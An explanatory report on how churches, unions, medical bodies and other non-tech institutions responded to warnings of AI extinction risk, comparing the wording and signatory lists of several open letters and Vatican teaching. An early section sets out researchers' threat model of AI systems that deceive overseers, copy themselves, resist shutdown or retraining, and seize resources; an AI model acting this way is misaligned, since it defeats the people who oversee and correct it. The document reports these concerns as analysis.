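# Which institutions outside the tech industry endorsed AI extinction risk, and why

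## The 2023 warnings and what counts as an endorsement

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when two American nonprofits each published a short text signed by well-known people. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to halt their most ambitious work for at least six months, and the Center for AI Safety published one sentence on extinction. Most of the early signatories worked on AI, but because the danger would affect everyone, churches, trade unions, medical associations, disarmament groups and human rights organisations have since had to decide whether to take it up. What each institution endorsed depends on the exact wording of the text and on whether the person who signed it had authority to speak for the institution.

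### The argument for extinction risk

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, set out the usual reasoning before a Canadian parliamentary committee. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers train such systems instead of writing them line by line, and they understand the result poorly. Krueger compared the process to growing something rather than building it. Giving a system the goals its developers want is called alignment, and researchers can currently do this only approximately. A small alignment error in a chatbot produces a false or offensive answer, but Krueger argued that even a small error in a superintelligent system might lead it to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own goals.

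Those who fear extinction doubt that people would still be able to switch off and repair a faulty AI system. Shutting down or retraining a system with the wrong goal would stop it from achieving that goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent its operators from doing either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes fears of systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown, and of AI that improves AI faster than people can follow. Krueger finds limited comfort in safety tests because they can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. None of this requires a conscious machine, as Krueger told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press in 2023. People might also cause a catastrophe by using an obedient system to design biological weapons.

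Each step is open to dispute. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that some sceptics thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat. That objection has become weaker as AI systems have grown more autonomous and begun to speed up AI research. It is harder to settle whether errors in a system's goals would show up in weaker systems, while people can still correct them, or only in a system too capable to correct. Someone who expects to see these errors early can accept that alignment is imperfect and still think extinction very unlikely.

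Researchers who accept the argument often estimate the odds of extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated 10% to 20%. These are personal judgements, and Axios observed that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The warnings also concern different outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had long expected gradual progress and eventual safety, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control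 in the very near term. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" in that event, which would still fall short of extinction. The wider term existential risk covers both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but AI systems hold all political power. An institution that warns of existential risk is therefore not necessarily warning of extinction.

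### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later and identified the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as founders of the institute. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. They proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance.

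The demand was narrower than is often assumed, as it allowed other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" and suggests the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of "more powerful".

The pause letter does not contain the word "extinction". The closest passages are two questions about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two other questions concern propaganda and the automation of jobs. Someone who worried only about unemployment could sign the letter in good conscience, so a signature is poor evidence of belief in extinction risk.

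Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. All other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found in *Why They're Worried* that the institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. After that, anyone could sign through a form on the website. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the agreed date, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks. It now confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review every published name. It marks a signature as verified only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration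 by that person.

By September 2023 the pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec had reported more than 50,000 a few months earlier. The higher figure probably includes submitted names that had not passed the checks. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on totals from an open form.

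### The extinction statement

The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May 2023. Krueger initiated it, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organised it. Its signatories endorsed a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposed interventions "dilutes the message". A longer text would also give people more reasons to refuse, since "people might object to small details", as he told Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The short statement did unite experts who disagreed, but it gives no probability, date, policy or account of how the deaths would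 come about. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can therefore sign it alongside someone who thinks it is one in two.

Hendrycks explained the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The public gave little thought to pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world equally unprepared. Nuclear war was the hopeful example, because governments have cooperated to reduce that risk and could make a comparable effort again. Whether or not the organisers planned it, medical bodies and disarmament groups could also read the statement as related to their existing work on preventing disease and nuclear war.

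The organisers began with a few prominent AI experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The text then went round the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. By its release, more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, which was easier with hundreds of names than with tens of thousands.

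Manufacturers rarely warn that their product might kill everyone, so the signatures from AI companies gave the statement much of its authority, but they also gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious. Meyer, for example, remarked that the statement made the technology seem more powerful and committed the companies to nothing.

### Three separate claims

Public discussion of these texts often conflates three positions: that AI could cause human extinction, that developers should pause or stop some of their work, and that humans must keep control of AI. The first is a claim about what might happen, and the other two are demands. The Center for AI Safety drew part of this distinction in 2025, when it explained that it had meant its own one-sentence statement to establish a consensus about risk, whereas the Future of Life Institute's first letter had called for a pause in training.

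A third text, the superintelligence statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, combines all three. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Extinction appears only in the preamble, as the last item in a list of concerns that starts with economic obsolescence and includes lost freedoms and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

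| Text | AI could cause extinction | Development should pause or stop | Humans must keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No such claim | Yes, for at least six months, above the level of GPT-4 | Implicit in the question about loss of control |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | No such demand | No such demand |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | In the preamble only, as one concern among several | Yes, for superintelligence, until it meets two conditions | Yes, as part of one condition |

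The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, warned of grave danger from AI without asking anyone to stop building it. In February 2024 they joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter that named ungoverned AI among the world's existential threats, alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and asked world leaders to govern the technology. The AI companies had already taken a similar position. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause in March 2023, O'Brien reported, and executives from all three signed the extinction statement in May.

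There are other ways to hold one of the three positions without another. Most of the early pause-letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not foresee an apocalypse, though they had called for a pause. Human control is the easiest position to hold alone, because an organisation can want a person to decide who lives and dies on a battlefield without having an opinion about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons.

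### Grades of endorsement

A personal signature commits only the person who gives it, even when their title appears beside it. The Center for AI Safety's published list includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nicholas Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, but their signatures don't show that either institution endorsed the statement. The Center's sign-up form asked for a name, a work email address, a title and an affiliation. Verifying an email address can confirm who signed, but not whether a board voted to endorse the statement. The distinction is clearest with Meta, because a research scientist at Meta AI signed but the company's leaders did not, and nobody would take that one signature for the company's position.

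A signature by an affiliated body, such as a commission, institute, regional branch or member organisation, carries somewhat more weight. The body signs in its own name, while the larger institution it belongs to does not sign. If one local branch of a national union signed a letter on AI, the signature would commit the branch but not the union. Such a signature shows that the idea has organised support inside the institution, which one person's signature cannot show.

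An institution that signs a statement in its own name takes responsibility only for what the text contains. A union that signed a demand for human control of AI would have endorsed only that demand, even if its president were privately alarmed about AI. The same caution applies to the word "existential" in the letter from The Elders.

The strongest grade of endorsement is an institution's own official text stating the extinction claim, such as a resolution that delegates pass, a policy that a governing board adopts or a document of formal religious teaching. The institution has chosen the words and put them through its own procedure, where members could object. But the text has to assert the danger. A policy paper that only reports that some experts fear extinction does not commit the institution to that view.

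### Rejection and silence

An institution rejects the extinction claim when it says in its own name that the danger is unreal or too speculative to deserve a place in policy. Individuals who reject the claim speak only for themselves, as do individuals who sign a statement. Concern about present harms from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss, does not count as rejection. The organisers of both 2023 texts shared that concern. A week after releasing its statement, the Center for AI Safety backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a group known for its work on present harms, to make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause.

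Everything else counts as silence, including long AI policies that never mention the subject. Silence is weak evidence of either view. Krueger said human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared discussing it would damage their careers. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Even people who speak openly about the risk can be missing from a list of signatories. Elon Musk signed the pause letter but was not among the first signatories of the extinction statement, though he has put the risk as high as 20%.

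Those cases concern AI researchers and executives, so they don't show that bishops or union officers privately had the same fears. Their organisations have more ordinary reasons to say nothing. The organisers of the 2023 warnings went first to AI experts, so many institutions probably never received a request. Others may regard the question as outside their competence, or have no procedure for taking a position on it between conferences. Some may think the idea absurd and see no need to say so.

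## Who signed: the lists of 2023, 2025 and 2026

Individual people signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the signatories that the Future of Life Institute announced for its superintelligence statement in October 2025 were also individuals. Trade unions and religious organisations first appear in their own names on the list for the Pro-Human Declaration, a set of AI principles that the institute and a coalition of other groups released in March 2026. The wording had also changed by then, and the declaration does not mention extinction, so these signatures do not show that the institutions had come to see extinction as a danger.

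### The two lists of 2023

The Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810 signatures on the pause letter. The sign-up form invited each reader to add "your own signature", and the institute's rules for verifying names refer to a "person", so an organisation had no obvious way to sign. The signatories almost certainly include some ministers, nurses and union officials, but they did not make the letter newsworthy. TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* singles out the author Yuval Noah Harari, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. Rotenberg, Harris and Raskin led campaign groups rather than AI companies, but they already worked on technology.

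The Center for AI Safety sorted the signatories of the extinction statement into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second label covers people inside the technology industry as well as outside it. Of the first 50 signatories, 21 carry that label, and nine of those worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Several of the other twelve had spent years working on other large dangers. Angela Kane was a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore directed a centre on strategic weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks. The climate writer Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, also signed.

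In its press release, the Center for AI Safety listed the professions behind the statement, from philosophers, legal scholars and economists to scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. It mentioned no clergy, union officers or practising doctors, and none appear among the first 50 names. The prominent signatories from outside the tech industry in 2023 were mostly scholars and former officials, who can sign as individuals without asking a board or a congress of delegates. They lent the statement some authority from disarmament and climate science, but did not bring in the organisations of those fields.

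### The superintelligence statement of 2025

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is dated 22 October 2025, the day the superintelligence statement was launched. On the Future of Life Institute's website, the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces the launch as that day's news but is dated 27 March 2026, while the index of open letters dates the statement 22 September 2025. The March date probably marks a later upload. It falls about three weeks after the release of the Pro-Human Declaration, so anyone relying on it would put the two texts in the wrong order and conclude that unions had signed before the best-known clergy did.

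Davies reported in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* that more than 850 public figures had signed at the launch. The public could also sign, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 signatures in its newsletter. The total on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* later stood at 71,390, including 5,000 names collected by the campaign group Ekō. The institute has since put the total at 134,015.

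The organisers now advertised clergy among the signatories. Hardin's release highlights Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The release lists the disarmament campaigner Beatrice Fihn as a Nobel laureate, but the 2017 Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which Fihn then directed. It is easy to confuse a well-known leader with their organisation, and the same confusion can make a director's personal signature look like the support of a whole campaign.

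Political figures from left and right signed as well. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. (Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher.) Davies noted that Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who by then worked at Microsoft, had not signed this call for a prohibition. Both had signed the 2023 statement on reducing extinction risk.

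Organisations could take part in 2025, though the organisers gave this option little prominence and Hardin's release names only people. *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a kit of ready-made social media posts, invites readers to join "thousands of individuals" but includes a template to which anyone "signing on behalf of an organization" can add a logo.

Signing this statement endorsed the extinction risk less directly than signing the 2023 sentence did. The Future of Life Institute put its list of concerns, which ends with "even potential human extinction", under the heading "Context". The prohibition comes under a separate heading, "Statement", which is the only place the signatories' "we" appears. Signatories put their names to a page that treats extinction as a legitimate concern, but they did not assert that it could happen. The 2023 statement was a single sentence about the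 risk of extinction, so its signatories endorsed that concern directly.

The two organisations also described their aims differently. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". People can oppose the rush for many reasons. Of the signatories whom Hardin quotes, only the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, mention extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and Kim objected to building machines "we cannot control". They may also fear extinction, but they don't say so in these comments.

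### The wording of the Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. The third principle repeats the 2025 statement's demand almost word for word. However, the 2025 statement required a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", while the declaration requires a consensus that it "can be done" that way. The new condition is easier to meet, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies would use it.

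Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the text. The preamble lists dangers similar to those in the 2025 list, including dangers to national security and civil liberties, but now ends with privacy and democratic governance. It mentions "altering or replacing humanity itself" as the wish of an "influential fringe", not as an accident with a misaligned machine.

Several principles do address the steps by which an AI catastrophe might happen. They rule out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and they require an off-switch for powerful systems. Another principle says executives should face criminal penalties for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". The principle closest to existential risk opposes AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Readers who believe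 in extinction risk will recognise the reasoning, but others can accept all of these rules as ordinary caution with dangerous machinery.

The wording above the principles loosens the commitment further. Signatories "agree with the spirit" of what follows, so an institution could sign while objecting to individual principles. Only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble. In 2023, the institute had similarly noted that its answers about the pause letter did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

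Signing the declaration therefore meant endorsing human control of AI and, in spirit, a conditional prohibition of superintelligence, along with many other demands, including clear labels on AI-generated content and protection for children from chatbots that cultivate emotional attachment. It did not mean accepting that AI could kill everyone, or any estimate of the odds. A teachers' union and a family institute might both have signed mainly to protect children, though for different reasons. Still, the prohibition appears near the top of the document, and an organisation that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have had reason to object to it, so a signature is at least weak evidence that the organisation's leaders took the technology seriously.

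Some supporters used stronger language than the declaration. The campaign group Ekō wrote in its own words on its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out". Another version of the petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, asks signers to support the declaration's five headings and only links to the individual principles, including the one on superintelligence. Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that Altman and Elon Musk no longer even blink at "an existential threat to humanity". His organisation signed the declaration, which does not make that accusation.

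### People and institutions on the 2026 list

*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the declaration, separates "organizational supporters" from "individual endorsers", which makes this list much more useful than the earlier ones for tracing institutional support. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. By May 2026, the list on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had grown to about 310 entries for organisations, 14 of them repeats.

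The clearest institutional signatures came from two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents film, television and radio performers. Both signed as organisations. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, also signed as an individual, as did two members of SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles local board. Each union's support for the declaration is therefore on record, but the list does not show who inside the union decided to sign.

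The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, is a less straightforward case. The Verge reported at first that the federation had signed and then had to correct Nguyen's article, because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The mistake came from information supplied by the Future of Life Institute. It is an understandable one, since the two bodies work closely together. When the AFL-CIO announced its own programme on AI, its press release quoted Ed Wytkind, the interim executive director of the Technology Institute, in support. The institute's signature shows organised interest in the declaration close to the federation's leadership, but it leaves the AFL-CIO itself uncommitted. Even the organisers of a list can blur this distinction, so a claim that a large institution has signed is worth checking against the list itself. (Nguyen's article also includes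 a "Screen Writers Guild" among the signatories. Hardin's release has no such name, and Nguyen probably meant SAG-AFTRA.)

The same difference appears between two evangelical signatories. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, both signed in 2025. Both are also among the individual endorsers of 2026, with their organisations printed beside their names, but only Moore's organisation also signed in its own right. Judging by the list, the Congress of Christian Leaders supports the declaration and the National Association of Evangelicals has taken no position on it.

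Other religious organisations on the list include the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. No church denomination had signed as of May 2026. Clergy signed as individuals, including at least six rabbis and the Catholic sister Nancy Usselmann, who directs Pauline Media Studies. David Barstow also signed personally, giving his position as a commissioner of the World Council of Churches, a worldwide fellowship of denominations.

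No national medical association signed either. Several doctors signed as individuals, including a retired physician from the City of Hope cancer centre and psychiatrists in private and university practice. Todd Essig came closest to speaking for a professional body, as founder and chair of the American Psychoanalytic Association's commission on artificial intelligence. Essig's signature is evidence of interest among people who advise the profession, and someone in that position may well influence what an association later decides about AI.

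About half of the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of the website work mainly on AI or digital technology, including PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute itself. Their support is little evidence that the idea has spread beyond those fields. Common Cause, which campaigns on democratic government, is better evidence of outside interest, though it is counted twice because its national organisation and California branch are listed separately.

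### When institutions began to sign

The four lists suggest that people outside the tech industry signed almost only as individuals in 2023, and institutions joined in their own names in 2026.

| List | Signatures | Organisations | Outsiders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | No separate place for them | Authors and heads of technology campaign groups, as individuals |
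| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 at release | No separate place for them | Disarmament specialists, climate scientists and legal scholars, as individuals |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 134,015 | Could take part, but the launch release named only people | Clergy, former political leaders and a retired military commander, as individuals |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | No public total for individuals; about 310 entries for organisations by May 2026 | Signed in their own names | Two unions, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and religious associations; clergy and doctors as individuals |

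The change is partly because the 2023 lists had no place for organisations, so their absence that year is not evidence that they had considered the warning and turned it down. Some of their founders or leaders were already willing to sign. Rotenberg, Harris and Raskin signed the pause letter personally in 2023, and three years later their groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Center for Humane Technology, signed the declaration as organisations.

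Some institutions had also backed earlier letters. In October 2023, Encode Justice joined the Future of Life Institute to ask for three American policies on present and future harms. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that already campaigned on AI, so its involvement is weak evidence about outsiders. The Elders, whose joint letter of February 2024 has 2,672 signatures, are an exception to the pattern, because their agenda is much wider and they acted in their own name two years before the declaration. Their letter also used the word "existential", which the declaration does not use.

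The bigger difficulty is that in 2026 the organisers both sought out organisations and offered them a text that left out extinction. The effects of these two changes can't be separated using the lists alone. Unions might have signed the single sentence of 2023 if they had been asked as unions, or refused to sign the 2026 declaration if it had opened with the death of all humans. The 2023 statement united its signatories by being short, while the declaration had 33 principles, broad enough to include something most groups already wanted, and required agreement only in spirit. That approach brought in far more institutions, but their signatures are harder to interpret, and none of them endorsed the extinction claim by signing.

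### How far the lists can be trusted

The 2026 list is open to the public, and nobody appears to have cleaned it up. One professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul appears at least four times. The individual signatories include a seventh grader and a boy who gives his age as twelve. Many of the organisations are very small firms. A company with a handful of staff counts the same as the American Federation of Teachers, so the count of 310 organisations is almost no guide to how many people they represent. Ekō's petition aims for a million names, a total that would mostly reflect the reach of Ekō's mailing list.

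Signatories' job titles also go out of date. The extinction statement still lists Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI, his position in 2023. This matters for institutions when a leader leaves office, because the successor inherits the organisation's commitments but not the leader's personal signature.

A signature does not show how an organisation made its decision or which of the 33 principles led it to sign. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, might have debated the declaration at length or left the decision to its president, and its entry would look the same. Finding out would require the institution's own resolutions and policies, or testimony from people who took part.

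None of the four organisers' lists shows who declined. If a hundred churches had rejected the declaration, the published list would look the same. The National Association of Evangelicals may be absent because it refused, because a request never reached its board, or because Kim signed without raising the matter there.

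## Religious bodies

A church's own teaching and resolutions are better evidence of its beliefs than its agreement with someone else's statement. The Catholic Church has officially called the possible destruction of humanity by AI a danger that "demands serious attention", but it considers deliberate misuse more pressing and has not asked developers to stop. Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI two weeks after the 2023 extinction statement but did not warn that AI could destroy humanity. The religious leaders who called for a ban on superintelligence mostly did so as individuals, and their reasons do not depend on a forecast that everyone will die.

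### Human survival in *Antiqua et Nova*

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence, written by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January, two weeks before its publication. Most of its 117 paragraphs cover topics such as work, medical care, schooling, deepfakes and surveillance.

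The departments discuss human survival in the part on warfare. They first condemn weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. They then observe that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, they write, some AI researchers fear an "existential risk", meaning that the technology could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". This definition is broader than the usual one, since humanity could survive the loss of a region, but it includes extinction.

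The departments reported these fears and then began their next sentence with "This danger demands serious attention". "This danger" could refer only to what the researchers had said, but people do not usually ask for serious attention to a danger they think is imaginary. The passage is therefore best read as a cautious institutional endorsement of the idea that AI could end humanity, though the departments did not estimate the odds.

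The departments also describe the risks from AI itself as "theoretical" and call its misuse by malicious people "the more immediate and pressing concern". The signatories of the extinction statement had asked for more, as they wanted the risk of extinction treated as a global priority. Misuse and extinction can overlap, since someone might use an obedient system to start a pandemic. The departments seem to have been thinking mainly of this sort of human wrongdoing. They quote John Paul II's remark that people can turn the world into a garden or "a pile of rubble", and they fear that humanity will spiral "into self-destruction".

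The departments repeat Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." They do not ask for a pause in training AI systems or a prohibition of superintelligence. Near the end, they describe technological progress as part of God's plan for creation and say believers should give that progress the right direction.

### Control, superintelligence and the human body

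The Vatican note discusses control much earlier, in a passage on moral responsibility. The departments write that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but that people may become less able to control systems that learn independently. They therefore ask what would keep such systems working "for the good of people and not against them".

That is close to the alignment problem, though the departments' diagnosis differs from Krueger's. They assume the system will have the goal its makers assigned and worry about what happens as it pursues that goal. They keep responsibility with people, which matters a great deal in Catholic ethics, but they do not address the possibility many alignment researchers fear most, that a system could acquire a goal nobody chose.

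The note mentions early on that some people think artificial general intelligence could one day achieve superintelligence. The departments report a fear that such possibilities, "even if hypothetical, could one day eclipse the human person". They do not say how close the technology might be. In a footnote, they add that even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", performing tasks without understanding them as a person does.

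Another footnote discusses transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits with technology, and posthumanists, who expect technology to alter people so much that they will no longer be human in the present sense. The departments reject both views for treating the body as an obstacle. In Catholic teaching a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so discarding the body to improve the mind would destroy part of what gives the person dignity. This objection would apply even if people gladly gave up being human and nobody died. That future would be an existential catastrophe by Catholic standards, although a posthumanist might call it progress.

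### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Francis died in April 2025. His successor took the name Leo XIV partly in reference to Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the Industrial Revolution. Kim Daniels said at a Council on Foreign Relations webinar (2026) that Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and that the new encyclical is the most significant text of his pontificate so far.

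The encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared on 25 May 2026. In it, Leo asked for robust regulation and for developers to serve the common good instead of profit (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, Associated Press). Such regulation would let companies keep building AI under stricter rules, so it is a smaller demand than the one in the pause letter.

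Leo's call to "disarm" AI therefore appears to be about the purposes AI serves, although it is easy to misread as a demand to dismantle the technology. *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death’* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026), which reports on a launch that the AI company Anthropic attended, takes its headline from Leo's harshest phrase. An instrument of domination harms people because somebody uses it to dominate them. Disarming it would mean ending such uses, on the battlefield and in economic life, which probably leaves room for other kinds of AI. Guru Sethupathy, an executive at the software company Optro, had a similar impression and said that Leo and the Vatican "are not against AI".

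The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026) reports the same reaction, along with a complaint from technologists that the encyclical never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The omission is surprising because *Antiqua et Nova* discusses both. Leo may have left them out partly to avoid repeating earlier documents. In a footnote to his third chapter, he refers readers to *Antiqua et Nova*, several of Francis's messages and a February 2026 theological study of scenarios for humanity's future, and says that he will recall only "a few essential elements". The footnote does not withdraw the earlier passage on existential risk, so that passage still stands.

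In September 2025 a group of scientists, writers and technology leaders had also appealed directly to Leo and to all global leaders. Their appeal, Futura Network's *Fraternity in the age of AI*, asked that nobody be allowed to develop superintelligence until there was clear public consent and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute set almost exactly the same two conditions in its superintelligence statement a month later. According to *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues), the drafters included Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, as scientific coordinator, and Hinton, Russell and Tegmark as members of the working group.

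The appeal came out of the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which included a roundtable on AI, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), the pope welcomed the participants and named St Peter's Basilica among the organisers. The appeal's drafters called themselves "an independent roundtable" and hoped to persuade the pope, among others, so the text was not Vatican teaching. Eight months later, Leo published an encyclical on AI that did not include the appeal's central demand. He almost certainly knew about the demand, so he probably left it out deliberately.

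Benanti's reading of the encyclical suggests a reason. In an essay for *Nature*, which Zeale summarised, he described the text as "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf". On this reading, Leo was mainly concerned with power that a few companies and governments already hold, and had little need to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. The encyclical has nevertheless led to work on catastrophic risk. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) described a Vatican-hosted meeting of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war in July 2026 as an outgrowth of it.

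### The authority of the two documents

An encyclical is a formal letter of teaching that a pope issues in his own name, and it ranks above a note from Vatican departments. *Antiqua et Nova* is such a note, approved by the pope, but an unusual one. *AI and the Vatican* points out that the doctrinal department normally publishes notes to correct errors or reaffirm contested truths of faith, and that this one had neither purpose. Filipović, a professor of social ethics in Vienna, calls it a doctrinal note that summarises what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI.

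The document with more authority is therefore less explicit about superintelligence. Even in *Antiqua et Nova*, the sentence on existential risk is a judgement about technology and the opinions of researchers, so a Catholic can believe that AI could never kill everyone without denying an article of faith. The teaching on dignity and moral responsibility is far more binding, and more useful to Catholics who want to restrict AI.

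Several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops drew on that teaching in their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), which urged Congress to adopt a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles.

### The Southern Baptist resolution

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* is older than either Vatican text. Messengers, the delegates of Southern Baptist churches, passed it at their annual meeting in New Orleans, held on 13 and 14 June 2023. The denomination's policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC, 2023), announced that no other national denomination had yet adopted a definitive statement on AI ethics, and that it would base its own advocacy on this one.

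Kristen Ferguson, the vice chair of the committee that presented the resolution, told Baptist Press (2023) that the reason for it was that people were increasingly using the technology, though the timing might suggest a response to the extinction statement. The committee had discussed whether it was time for a resolution.

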